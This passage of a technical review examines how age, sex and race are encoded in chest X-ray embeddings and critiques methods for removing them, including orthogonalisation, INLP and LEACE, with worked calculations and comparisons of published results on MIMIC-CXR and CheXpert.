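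Prominent encoding of sex or race does not have to interfere with the encoding of disease. In the network trained on disease, sex and race together, the first mode mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. Comparisons by sex or race showed no significant differences along the second mode. But the separation was incomplete, because images with effusion and images with no finding also differed along the first mode.

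Glocker and colleagues then tested diagnosis by training a linear head and two MLP heads on Google's frozen embeddings. They set each model's cut-off to give an overall false-positive rate of 20 percent. Their main measure was Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Compared with each model's average across the subgroups, J was 6.8 to 7.8 percent lower for women on "No Finding" and 10.7 to 11.6 percent lower for Black patients on pleural effusion.

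These are relative losses in J at one cut-off. With the linear head, J for effusion was 0.44 for Black patients and 0.51 for White patients, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for the baseline. The disparities in AUROC were nearly the same for both encoders. AUROC was lower for Black patients than for White patients by 0.03 with the linear head and 0.02 with the baseline, and lower for women than for men on "No Finding" by 0.02 with both. The extra disparity therefore appears mainly at the cut-off, where it would matter in a hospital, and much less in how well the models rank patients.

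The study also cannot show that encoding caused the disparity. The baseline was trained on CheXpert images with all of its weights adjusted, whereas Google's encoder was frozen and had been trained mostly on images from India. The models built on Google's encoder did worse for every group on some findings. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), their AUROC was 0.79 to 0.82, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the baseline. Two encoders are also too few for shortcut testing, the correlation check in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*.

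### Regressing the head's output on the attributes

A regression can examine the head's predictions instead of the embedding. It takes the head's score s for each patient, before conversion to a probability, and fits an equation such as

s = β₀ + β₁·age + β₂·male + β₃·Black + β₄·Asian + error.

Each coefficient is the average difference in score associated with an attribute when the others are held constant, and its p-value comes from a test of whether the coefficient is zero. These coefficients relate more directly to the diagnosis than a probe's results do. But even a head that ignores the attributes will give different average scores to groups with different rates of disease.

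In the earlier made-up example, 40 percent of men and 10 percent of women are sick, and the signs of disease average 1.5 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones. Suppose a head's score consists of these signs alone. The average score is then 0.6 for men and 0.15 for women. With 1,000 patients of each sex, the difference of 0.45 is more than eight times its standard error. The regression therefore shows a highly significant effect of sex, although the head does not use sex to compute the score.

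Adding the true diagnosis to the equation brings the coefficient for sex to zero in this example. In real data, however, the adjustment usually relies on labels from radiologists' reports and inherits any bias in them.

The coefficient can also be zero when the head is less accurate for one group. In the earlier example where women's images are noisier, the head ranks women less accurately, but the coefficient is zero because men and women have the same average score.

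Balancing the sample is an alternative to adjusting the equation. Glocker and colleagues balanced age and disease prevalence across racial groups, then applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the scores of their CheXpert disease model. The scores for "No Finding" and pleural effusion did not differ significantly between men and women, even though a probe could predict sex from the embedding. Effusion scores for Black patients differed from those for White patients (p = 0.00025) and Asian patients (p < 0.0001). The balancing makes unequal prevalence an unlikely explanation, but differences in severity, labeling or how staff took the images remain possible.

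### Deleting coordinates

If sex occupied only a few coordinates of the embedding, deleting them would easily remove it. Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, tested this for age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance. They used images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with embeddings from Google's encoder (1,376 numbers each) and BiomedCLIP (512 numbers each).

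Santos and colleagues trained MLP probes and ranked the coordinates by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in a coordinate affects the probe's output. They then deleted the top 10, 20 or 50 percent and retrained the probes. Retraining is essential because a probe that loses the inputs it relied on most may fail even when the same information is available elsewhere. With up to half of the coordinates deleted, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and the results for the other attributes barely changed. They conclude that demographic information is spread redundantly across the whole embedding.

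A classifier can predict sex accurately from many coordinates that each differ only slightly between men and women. Suppose that each of 512 coordinates differs by 0.2 standard deviations, and that their noise is independent. One coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.56, all 512 together give 0.999, and any 256 of them give 0.988. Real coordinates are correlated, but the differences seem to be small and widespread. Sourget and colleagues compared the average embeddings of patient groups and found slight differences across many coordinates, whereas the difference between image and text embeddings was concentrated in a few.

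The accuracy of disease prediction also stayed stable in the experiment by Santos and colleagues, so this redundancy is not specific to demographics. The experiment is evidence against removing information by deleting coordinates, but methods that remove directions may still work. In the calculation above, the entire difference between men and women lies along one direction, the sum of the 512 coordinates, and subtracting that direction would eliminate it.

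*Fairness of AI Models in Vector Embedded Chest X-Ray Representations* (Bahre et al., 2024) reports reduced demographic signals in embeddings from the same two collections. This can still be consistent with the results above, because the paper studies embeddings as substitutes for the original images. An embedding may contain less information about the patient than the image does and still contain enough to predict sex.

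### Combining detectors

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) propose running many tests and counting how many agree. Their software contains more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts, which are signals that a model may exploit even though they are unrelated to the disease. They benchmarked the 13 methods that need only embeddings and labels, including a probe, a clustering method, statistical tests of each coordinate, and comparisons of a model's predictions between groups. Each method either flags a shortcut or does not.

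They first ran 12 of the detectors on artificial embeddings with 128, 256 or 512 coordinates. (The thirteenth needs two attributes at once.) Some of these datasets were null, meaning that the attribute had no effect on the embedding and any alarm was false. Three detectors raised an alarm on every null dataset:

- Bias Direction PCA, which looks for a direction that separates the groups
- SIS (sufficient input subsets), which looks for a small set of coordinates that is enough to predict the attribute
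- Demographic Parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction

Two more detectors always raised false alarms on longer embeddings: a geometric one based on group averages at 256 coordinates or more, and one called Frequency at 512. Requiring at least seven alarms out of 12 eliminated the false positives.

The next test used 2,000 CheXpert images and seven encoders: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, DINOv2, RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP. Six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, and six or seven flagged age and race. Excluding the three detectors that always give a positive result, the counts dropped to three to five out of ten for sex, and three or four for age and race. On about 1,500 MIMIC-CXR images with four of the encoders, the counts with the same exclusion were only two or three.

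Even the adjusted counts are too high because they include Frequency. RAD-DINO's embeddings have 768 coordinates, more than the length at which Frequency failed on null data. When Frequency is also excluded, only the clustering method still flags race in MIMIC-CXR for RAD-DINO and the two vision transformers. The seven-alarm rule, however, is too strict. It would miss sex in RAD-DINO's MIMIC-CXR embeddings, which got six alarms, although a probe identified sex with an F1 score of 0.990.

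The probe flagged sex for most encoders but never race. Cajas and colleagues infer that the encoding of race is weaker, more distributed or nonlinear. It may well be weaker, but nonlinearity is a poor explanation, because Kim and colleagues' linear probes distinguished Black from White patients with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.90. The probe more likely missed race because the samples were small and the alarm threshold was fixed. Age and race set off the same detectors in every encoder, which Cajas and colleagues themselves attribute to thresholds that hide real differences.

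### Controls

CheXpert has about three images per patient. If a researcher divides the images at random, many patients will have one image in the training set and another in the test set. A probe can then match a test image to a patient in the training set and output that patient's attribute, and a k-NN classifier may find the patient's other image. This is a risk even for small models trained on frozen embeddings. Askari and Golnari could tell which records had been in the training data from the scores of disease heads trained on RAD-DINO's embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.694 for a linear head and 0.907 for an MLP. Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the data by patient, as Kim, Santos, Sourget and their colleagues all do.

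A probe's score also needs a baseline. Since a network with random weights can give an AUROC of 0.70 for race, a score of 0.78 does not mean much by itself. Askari and Golnari included DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, as a control. Probes predicted both sex (0.98 against 0.89) and race (0.76 against 0.68) better from its embeddings than from BiomedCLIP's. Ideally, none of the encoders should have been trained on the test collection. RAD-DINO's training data include CheXpert, so Askari and Golnari treat its results there as an upper bound. Shuffling the attribute among patients is a further check, because any signal that remains is spurious.

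Groups must be balanced because attributes are correlated. Black patients in CheXpert are on average five to eight years younger than patients in the other racial groups, so a race probe may partly be detecting age. Balance matters just as much when measuring errors. On MIMIC-CXR, the disease model of Glocker and colleagues had a false-positive rate for "No Finding" of 25 percent among Black patients, against a target of 20 percent for all patients. Resampling to equalise age and prevalence lowered this rate to 21 percent. Resampling did not help with pleural effusion on CheXpert, where the model still detected 72 percent of cases in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients.

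Glocker and colleagues do not list sex among the characteristics their resampling corrects for, although women account for 49 percent of the CheXpert scans of Black patients and 40 percent of those of White patients. Resampling also reuses images from small groups without adding new patients. The confidence interval for the effusion AUROC among Black patients narrowed from 0.85–0.88 to 0.84–0.85 after resampling, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

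A sound measurement includes results from both a linear and a nonlinear probe, with settings tuned on a separate set of patients. With only a linear probe, a researcher could wrongly conclude that MedCLIP barely encodes sex. The same error is possible after a linear correction, which may reduce a linear probe's performance to chance while an MLP can still predict the attribute.

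## Orthogonalisation: the calculation and its main test

Orthogonalisation is a linear correction of this kind. It regresses each embedding coordinate on the patients' attributes and keeps only the part that the regression fails to predict. Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues applied it to chest X-rays in a 2023 preprint first titled *Unreading Race*, which they revised in 2024. They presented a conference version, *Preventing Sensitive Information Leakage via Post-Hoc Orthogonalization*, in Sydney in June 2025.

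The technique was originally meant to make models easier to interpret. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, studied models that add a linear formula in known variables to the output of a neural network. The network can learn linear effects too, so the coefficients in the formula no longer have a clear meaning. To fix this, Rügamer subtracts from the network's output whatever a regression on the known variables explains, and adds the same amount to the formula. The total, and therefore the prediction, stays the same. Weber and colleagues do only the subtraction.

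### The projection

Let E be a matrix with one row for each of n images and one column for each of the d coordinates of the embedding. Let X be a matrix with the same n rows and a column for each attribute, such as age in years, an indicator that is 1 for men and 0 for women, and indicators for racial groups. X should also contain a column of ones, which gives the regression an intercept. Least squares yields the coefficients

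B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀE,

with one column of B for each coordinate of the embedding. The fitted values are XB, which is the same as PE if

P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The corrected embedding consists of the residuals,

Ẽ = E − PE = (I − P)E,

where I is the identity matrix. P is a projection. Given any column of n numbers, it returns the closest column that a weighted sum of the attributes can produce.

Weber and colleagues compute P from the QR decomposition X = QR. The columns of Q have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span the same space as the columns of X, while R is a triangular matrix. Substituting QR for X in the formula cancels R and leaves P = QQᵀ, so there is no need to invert XᵀX. For the 181,342 training images from MIMIC-CXR, P would have about 33 billion entries, but the computer doesn't have to store it, because multiplying Qᵀ by E and then Q by the result gives the same answer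 as PE.

The correction works because P leaves X unchanged, and P is symmetric, so Xᵀ(I − P) = 0. A linear head trained on the corrected embedding computes the scores s = Ẽw + b. For any weights w,

XᵀẼw = Xᵀ(I − P)Ew = 0.

Because X includes a column of ones, the values Ẽw average to zero, so a zero product with an attribute means zero correlation with it. The constant b shifts every score equally and does not change the correlations. So within these n images, no linear head can produce a score that correlates with age, sex or race, whatever its weights. The probability σ(s) can still correlate with them, because σ is nonlinear.

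### Four patients

Suppose the embedding has one coordinate, and the data contain two women with values of 1 and 3 and two men with values of 5 and 11. The regression on sex fits 2 + 6·male, which gives the average for each sex, 2 for women and 8 for men.

| Patient | Original value | Average for that sex | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Woman | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Man | 5 | 8 | −3 |
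| Man | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The matrices give the same result. The columns of Q are (½, ½, ½, ½) and (−½, −½, ½, ½), so QQᵀ has an entry of ½ where the row and column belong to patients of the same sex, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by QQᵀ replaces each value with the average for that patient's sex. In larger samples, the entry for two patients in the same group is 1 divided by the group's size. For a single binary attribute with an intercept, orthogonalisation therefore subtracts each group's mean from its members' values.

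After the correction both sexes average 0, so no weight on this coordinate can give men a higher average score than women. But the men's values are still more spread out, and a nonlinear probe could use that difference to predict sex.

Without the intercept (the column of ones), the regression would fit 8 for each man and 0 for each woman, leaving corrected values of 1, 3, −3 and 3. Women would average 2 and men 0, so the coordinate would still correlate with sex even though its product with the male indicator is zero. Including an indicator for every racial group has the same effect as a column of ones, because those indicators add up to 1 for each patient.

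With several attributes, the regression adds up a separate effect for each. This equalises the averages by sex and by race, but not for every combination of the two. For example, if four groups of equal size have a coordinate that averages 4 for Black women and 0 for White women, White men and Black men, the regression fits 3 for Black women, 1 for White women, 1 for Black men and −1 for White men. The corrected averages are then 1 for Black women and White men, and −1 for White women and Black men. The average is 0 for each sex and each race, but a head could still give Black women different scores from White women. An extra column for the product of the two indicators would remove this difference. Similarly, a single column for age removes only a straight-line trend, so a curved relationship with age would remain.

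### Correcting new patients

For new patients, Weber and colleagues compute a fresh projection from those patients' own attributes. If E* contains the new embeddings and X* = Q*R* contains the new attributes, the corrected embeddings are (I − Q*Q*ᵀ)E*. A hospital using the method this way must know every patient's age, sex and race at the time of prediction. It must also correct patients in batches, and the result for one patient depends on who else is in the batch. LEACE, a form of linear concept erasure, does not require patients' attributes at the time of prediction.

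Suppose a woman's coordinate is 5. If the only other woman in the batch has a value of 1, the women's average is 3 and the first woman's corrected value is 2. If the other woman has a value of 7, the average is 6 and the corrected value is −1. The first woman's radiograph is the same in both cases, but a head with a positive weight on this coordinate would give her a higher disease score in the first.

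If she is the only patient, her corrected value and every other coordinate of her embedding are 0, because a regression fits a single data point perfectly. Rügamer notes that the same happens whenever the attributes outnumber the patients. A column of ones, age, sex and two racial indicators make five columns, so even in a batch of five patients, every embedding becomes all zeros if the patients' attributes differ enough. The head then gives each of them the same probability, σ(b), whatever their X-rays show.

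Weber and colleagues point out that their method formally works even for a single test image, in that the attributes have no effect on the prediction afterwards. This holds only because a constant cannot correlate with anything. They also warn that the estimated effects have a large variance in small samples, and mention a rule of thumb from regression of ten patients per attribute, or twenty to be more careful. With age, sex and two racial indicators, that makes 40 or 80 patients.

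Such a rule does little for rare groups. If a patient is the only member of a racial group in the batch, the regression can use that group's indicator to fit the patient exactly, so the correction reduces the patient's embedding to zeros and removes every sign of disease. In the MIMIC-CXR test set used by Weber and colleagues, 2.7 percent of patients are Asian. A random batch of 40 patients from such a population has a 37 percent chance of including exactly one Asian patient.

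Rügamer studied how batch size affects predictions in networks that recompute the projection for each batch. In a simplified case with one known variable and one network feature, the variance of the added error shrinks in proportion to 1/b, where b is the batch size, and simulations with more variables came close to that rate. The projection can be switched off at prediction time in these networks because they have learned during training to produce features that are already uncorrelated with the known variables, but a frozen X-ray encoder has had no such training.

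A more stable option is to keep the regression coefficients B from the training data and compute z − xB for a new patient with embedding z and attributes x. Rügamer gives such a formula for new data. With the coefficients from the four patients above, the woman with a value of 5 gets 5 − 2 = 3, whether she is processed alone or in a batch. The hospital still needs her attributes, and the correlation is exactly zero only in the training data. It will be close to zero in new patients if they resemble the training patients.

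When the attributes are unknown, Weber and colleagues suggest correcting the head's weights instead of the embedding. The developer would adjust the weights using training data that include the attributes, and the finished model would need only the image. They cite Rügamer's paper for the procedure, but its formula for new data still uses the new patients' attributes.

A later paper from the same group, *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2024), has a version that fits the purpose. It trains the head to predict the finding as well as possible while keeping its predictions uncorrelated with the attributes in the training data. For a linear score and one binary attribute such as sex, the constraint is w·(m₁ − m₀) = 0, where w is the vector of weights and m₁ and m₀ are the average embeddings of men and women. For example, if the embedding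 has two coordinates, on which men average 6 and 2 higher than women, the constraint is 6w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, so weights of 1 and −3 are allowed and weights of 1 and 1 are not. Rügamer and colleagues apply the constraint to the predicted probabilities, which makes training a harder optimisation problem with no closed-form solution.

Correcting the head protects only that head's output. The embeddings do not change, so anyone who has them can still train a probe for sex or race, or a new head that relies on either.

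### The experiment on two hospitals

Weber and colleagues tested the correction with three encoders that differ in architecture and training.

- The CXR Foundation Model is the Google encoder described earlier. Its training used a supervised contrastive task in which the network learns to separate normal from abnormal images.
- CheSS is a self-supervised encoder trained on 4.8 million radiographs from South Korea.
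- The third is a DenseNet-121 disease classifier, with one version trained on MIMIC-CXR and another on CheXpert.

They ran CheSS and the classifier on both collections. For Google's encoder they used the embeddings that Google had already published for MIMIC-CXR, so they had five combinations of encoder and data.

The CheXpert test set is much larger than the MIMIC-CXR one. For MIMIC-CXR, the team used the official split, which has 42,148 patients for training and only 257 for testing. Those 257 patients have 3,041 scans, about twelve each. Based on the percentages in the paper, about 205 of the patients are White, 45 Black and 7 Asian. The CheXpert test set has 38,240 scans from 12,866 patients, of whom roughly 880 are Black and 2,030 Asian. The CheXpert results should therefore be given much more weight wherever the two disagree.

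For each finding, the team trained one logistic regression on the original embeddings and another on the corrected ones. They trained each model for ten passes through the data and repeated this from ten random starting points. They kept the settings fixed instead of tuning them, because they wanted to study the influence of age, sex and race, not to get the best diagnoses. They then regressed the models' scores on these three attributes.

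Before the correction, most attributes had highly significant coefficients. With Google's encoder on MIMIC-CXR, each additional ten years of age raised the score for pleural effusion by 0.42, which increases the predicted odds by about half. Black patients scored 0.694 lower than White patients of the same age and sex, which halves the odds. For cardiomegaly, Black patients scored 0.145 higher. The coefficients for Asian patients were small and often not significant. With CheSS, the age coefficient for effusion was more than twice as large on MIMIC-CXR as on CheXpert (3.529 and 1.679 per hundred years).

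These coefficients can reflect real differences in disease as well as bias, so Weber and colleagues go too far in interpreting them as evidence of bias in the predictions. Effusion, for example, may well be more common among older patients. The p-values are also likely to be too small, because an ordinary t-test treats every scan as an independent observation, and twelve scans of one patient are far from independent.

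### What the algebra guarantees

After orthogonalisation, every coefficient was 0 and every p-value was 1, as the method guarantees. The regression of the scores on the attributes computes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀs, and the projection makes every attribute's contribution to that expression zero. A coefficient of 0 gives a t-statistic of 0 and a p-value of 1. The result would be the same for a head with random weights or for embeddings of random noise. It also holds exactly in the test data, because the team recomputed the projection from the test patients' own attributes. The result confirms that the software works as intended, but it is not evidence about fairness in diagnosis.

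The probes seem to offer an independent check. Weber and colleagues trained linear models to predict sex, race and age from the embeddings before and after the correction. With Google's encoder, the AUROC for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. The table shows the results for all five combinations. The race figure is the average of the AUROCs for White, Black and Asian patients, and the age figure is the mean error in years.

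| Encoder and data | Sex, before | Sex, after | Race, before | Race, after | Age error, before | Age error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, MIMIC-CXR | 0.979 | 0.507 | 0.863 | 0.491 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| CheSS, MIMIC-CXR | 0.945 | 0.482 | 0.754 | 0.494 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Classifier, MIMIC-CXR | 0.832 | 0.456 | 0.649 | 0.497 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| CheSS, CheXpert | 0.946 | 0.499 | 0.786 | 0.500 | 9.3 | 13.9 |
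| Classifier, CheXpert | 0.868 | 0.496 | 0.724 | 0.500 | 10.7 | 13.9 |

The figures before the correction are real findings. They agree with the other evidence that sex is easier to predict than race, and they show that both are harder to predict from the embeddings of the encoder trained only to classify disease than from those of the other two encoders.

The figures after the correction, however, follow almost entirely from the algebra. If men and women have the same average in every coordinate of the training data, the best solution for a logistic regression is to give every coordinate a weight of zero and predict the same probability for everyone. The race probe in effect did this. It classified every corrected image as White, the largest group, so it identified all of the White patients and none of the others.

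The small deviations from 0.5, such as the 0.456 for sex, probably come from weights that had not quite reached zero when training stopped. The age results before the correction also suggest that training was too short. A linear regression has a single best solution, so runs that reach it should agree, but the age model on Google's embeddings explained 31 percent of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across the ten runs.

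Weber and colleagues conclude that nobody can recover the attributes from the corrected embeddings. Their experiment supports this only for linear models, since they did not try a nonlinear probe. In the later paper, Rügamer and colleagues are more cautious. They note that orthogonalisation does not make the predictions statistically independent of the attributes and that some dependence may remain.

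Plots of the embeddings along their first two principal components are more informative. Before the correction, the distributions for men and women were visibly shifted from each other along the second component for Google's encoder and CheSS on MIMIC-CXR. The correction necessarily removed this shift because it equalises the group averages along every direction. The overall shape of the embeddings and the separation of patients with and without effusion hardly changed, which the algebra does not guarantee.

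### Accuracy on the findings

The effect on diagnosis is an empirical question, and on average it was small. The AUROC across all 14 labels fell by 0.011 for Google's encoder and rose by 0.013 for CheSS on CheXpert. In the other three combinations it moved by 0.001. (The paper lists the change for CheSS on MIMIC-CXR as a loss of 0.14 percent, but its own figures show a rise.)

| Encoder and data | All labels, before | All labels, after | "No Finding", before | "No Finding", after |
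|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, MIMIC-CXR | 0.789 | 0.778 | 0.801 | 0.770 |
| CheSS, MIMIC-CXR | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.746 | 0.725 |
| Classifier, MIMIC-CXR | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.747 | 0.728 |
| CheSS, CheXpert | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.833 | 0.824 |
| Classifier, CheXpert | 0.720 | 0.721 | 0.854 | 0.844 |

Performance on "No Finding" got worse in every combination, by 0.009 to 0.031. Age is a strong predictor of this label, and a head trained on the corrected embeddings can no longer make much use of it.

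The improvements are more surprising. With CheSS on CheXpert, the AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.652 for pneumonia and from 0.672 to 0.700 for lung lesions. Subtracting group averages can help or harm, as the four patients from the earlier example show. Suppose the woman with a value of 3 and the man with a value of 11 are sick. The original values rank the sick woman below the healthy man, who has a value of 5, so one of the four pairs of a sick and a healthy patient is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.75. The corrected values are 1 and 3 for the sick patients and −1 and −3 for the healthy ones, so the AUROC rises to 1. If both men are sick and both women are healthy, the correction lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.5.

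In the first case, the correction helps because it compares each patient with others of the same sex. The corrected embedding therefore depends on the patient's recorded sex as well as the original embedding. A well-trained head could often make the same adjustment if the embedding encodes sex in its other coordinates. The heads in this experiment had little training and no tuning, so some of the gain may come from the corrected embeddings being easier to learn from, for instance because they are centred on zero.

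The exact size of these effects is uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of figures for the corrected embeddings. After the correction, the AUROC of Google's encoder for "No Finding" is 0.770 in the main text but 0.786 in the appendix, which would reduce the loss from 0.031 to 0.015. For cardiomegaly with CheSS on MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC rises from 0.750 to 0.751 in the main text but falls to 0.742 in the appendix. These discrepancies are several times larger than the variation between training runs. On CheXpert they are much smaller, at most 0.003 for cardiomegaly and "No Finding". Both sets of figures show the loss on "No Finding", but differences of about 0.01 on MIMIC-CXR are too uncertain to interpret.

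The appendix also reports a drop in detection that the AUROC does not show. With Google's encoder, the share of effusions that the model detected in MIMIC-CXR fell from 61 to 49 percent, and the share of enlarged hearts fell from 35 to 17 percent. Detection also fell with the other two encoders. For effusion, it went from 51 to 32 percent with CheSS and from 51 to 30 percent with the classifier. All three models correctly identified more of the images with no finding, but they also applied that label to more patients who were sick.

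The likely cause is the fresh projection for the test data. With an intercept, it centres the test embeddings on zero, as the earlier projection did for the training embeddings. The average score is then the same in both sets, even if the test patients are sicker, as they are in MIMIC-CXR. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the appendix imply that 18 percent of the test scans are labelled "No Finding", compared with a third of all studies in the collection. Centring removes the part of the score that reflects this difference, so fewer patients exceed the cut-off. On CheXpert, where the training and test patients are much more alike, the detection rate for effusion fell by less than two percentage points.

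A hospital could correct for this by choosing a new cut-off or by keeping the coefficients from the training data. If it did neither, and its patients were sicker than those in the training data, the corrected model would miss more disease, though its AUROC would hardly change.

### Differences between patient groups

Weber and colleagues also compared the AUROC in each subgroup with the overall AUROC, for effusion and cardiomegaly. The correction reduced the differences in most cases. On MIMIC-CXR, the Asian group differed most, and its shortfall for effusion with CheSS, for example, shrank from 12.54 percent to 7.76 percent. On CheXpert, the racial differences for cardiomegaly disappeared with both encoders.

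The MIMIC-CXR figures for Asian patients are close to meaningless because they come from seven people. If three of them had an effusion, there would be only twelve pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. With one scan each, a change in the order of a single pair would move the AUROC by 0.083, about twice the improvement in the example. Several scans per patient make the figure look smoother but add little information about Asian patients in general. The CheXpert result is much better supported, but it covers only the AUROC for one finding, not the errors at a cut-off.

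Some differences remained after the correction. Weber and colleagues attribute them to more complex relationships between the attributes and the outcomes. A simpler possible explanation is that the disease signal is weaker in one group's images, which subtracting an average cannot make up for. The preprint's abstract says that orthogonalisation makes it infeasible to predict the attributes directly and reduces subgroup disparities. The conference version's abstract omits both claims and says only that the correction removes the harmful effects on predictions while performance remains competitive.

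### Putting the attributes back in

Age and sex can be medically relevant, and a correction that discards them may discard useful evidence. Weber and colleagues respond that a model that needs this information should receive it openly. The developer first orthogonalises the embedding and then adds the attributes to the head as separate inputs:

s = w·z̃ + c₁·age + c₂·male + … + b,

where z̃ is the corrected embedding. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ then show how much each attribute contributes, and the developer can report them, question them or set them to zero.

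This is the other half of Rügamer's original method, which moves whatever it removes from the network's part into the linear formula. The predictions are the same as those of a head that receives the attributes together with the original embedding. For the four patients above, a head that uses the original coordinate with a weight of 1 computes scores of 1, 3, 5 and 11. These scores can also be written as 2 + 6·male plus the corrected values of −1, 1, −3 and 3, which shows that the model adds 6 points for being male.

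The coefficient, however, includes every average difference in score between men and women, even one caused by a real difference in how often they have the disease. If men have more effusions and the embedding detects them correctly, part of the 6 points reflects those effusions. Setting the coefficient to zero would then remove valid evidence of disease along with any reliance on sex itself.

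## Erasure maps that do not need the patient's attributes

Orthogonalisation needs the age, sex and race of every patient whose embedding it corrects. This is awkward for hospitals with incomplete records and for institutions that share embeddings instead of images, a use that He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. The alternative is to learn a fixed map from training patients with recorded attributes, then apply it to each new embedding without other information about the patient. The map has the form r(z) = Pz + b, where z is the embedding, P is a matrix and b is a vector. Three such methods come from research on text embeddings, where the attribute is often the gender of the person a text describes.

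### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It begins with an ordinary linear probe for the attribute, with scores w·z + b. Subtracting each embedding's component along w,

z − w(w·z)/(w·w),

makes this probe useless, because every patient now gets the score b. A new probe trained on the result may still predict the attribute, so the procedure removes that probe's direction too, and continues until no new probe beats guessing the largest group. For a binary attribute, each round costs the embedding one dimension.

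*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) uses four points to show why one round of removing a probe's direction may not be enough. Suppose two men have the embeddings (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and two women have (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The first coordinate is unrelated to sex, but the second minus the first is 1 for men and −1 for women, so the best probe has weights of −1 and 1. Removing that direction replaces both coordinates with their average, which is 1.5 and −0.5 for the men and 0.5 and −1.5 for the women. Men still average 1 more than women, and a second probe has an AUROC of 0.75. The second round removes the only direction left, and all four embeddings become (0, 0).

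Men and women have different averages only on the second coordinate, but the probe also uses the first, to cancel variation that both sexes share. The probe's direction therefore differs from the direction between the two averages, and INLP removes the useful first coordinate along with the second.

With real embeddings, the process can take hundreds of rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes to remove gender from the language model BERT's embeddings of 393,423 short biographies. Accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. The loss can be much larger when the attribute and the task are correlated. In another experiment, which classified tweets as happy or sad, INLP removed information about whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. When the two dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell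 only from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent. Some of that loss is intended, since the original classifier could use dialect to predict mood.

Many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed one direction from word embeddings, the difference between the two groups' averages. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the other relationships between words less. They found that most of INLP's effects came after linear classifiers could no longer predict the attribute. *Shielded Representations* (2023) reports that every round shortens the embeddings, which approach zero if the rounds continue.

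### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, computes the map in one step. It rests on a theorem about when linear prediction of an attribute is impossible. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

- Every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the attribute.
- Every group has the same average embedding.
- No linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.

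Equal averages are sufficient because of Jensen's inequality. For any linear classifier and any convex loss, such as the logistic loss, the average loss is at least as high as it would be if every man had the men's average embedding and every woman the women's. If the two averages are equal, everyone would then get the same score, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the loss of logistic regression.

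The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses. Suppose a linear score is −1, −1 and 2 for three men and 0 for each of three women. Both sexes average 0, but a cut-off at 1 classifies four of the six people correctly, and the score with its sign reversed has an AUROC of 0.67. A logistic regression fitted to this score would still give it a weight of zero.

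Many maps make the group averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Let μ be the average training embedding, Σ the covariance matrix of its coordinates, and C the matrix of their covariances with the attributes. The map is

r(z) = z − W⁻¹ΠW(z − μ), with W = Σ^(−1/2).

The matrix W "whitens" the embedding, which means that it rescales and mixes the coordinates until each has a variance of 1 and none correlates with another. Π is the projection onto the directions spanned by the columns of WC, the only whitened directions that correlate with the attributes. W⁻¹ converts the result back to the original units, and the formula subtracts it. (If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses take its place.)

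For the four patients, coding men as 1 and women as −1 gives

Σ = [1 1; 1 2], C = (0, 1) and W = [3 −1; −1 2]/√5,

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The table follows each patient through the calculation.

| Patient | Original | Whitened | Attribute direction removed | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| Woman | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
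| Man | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| Woman | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

The average embedding is now (0, 0) for both sexes. The map replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, so a new patient with the embedding (3, 4) gets (3, 3) regardless of sex. Setting the second coordinate to zero would also make the averages equal, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1. LEACE changes the embeddings less because the first coordinate partly predicts the second, so the map can use it to reconstruct part of the second.

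The relation to orthogonalisation is close. For a single attribute a, with c as its covariances with the coordinates, the two corrections are

orthogonalisation: z − c·(a − ā)/Var(a)

LEACE: z − c·â/Var(â),

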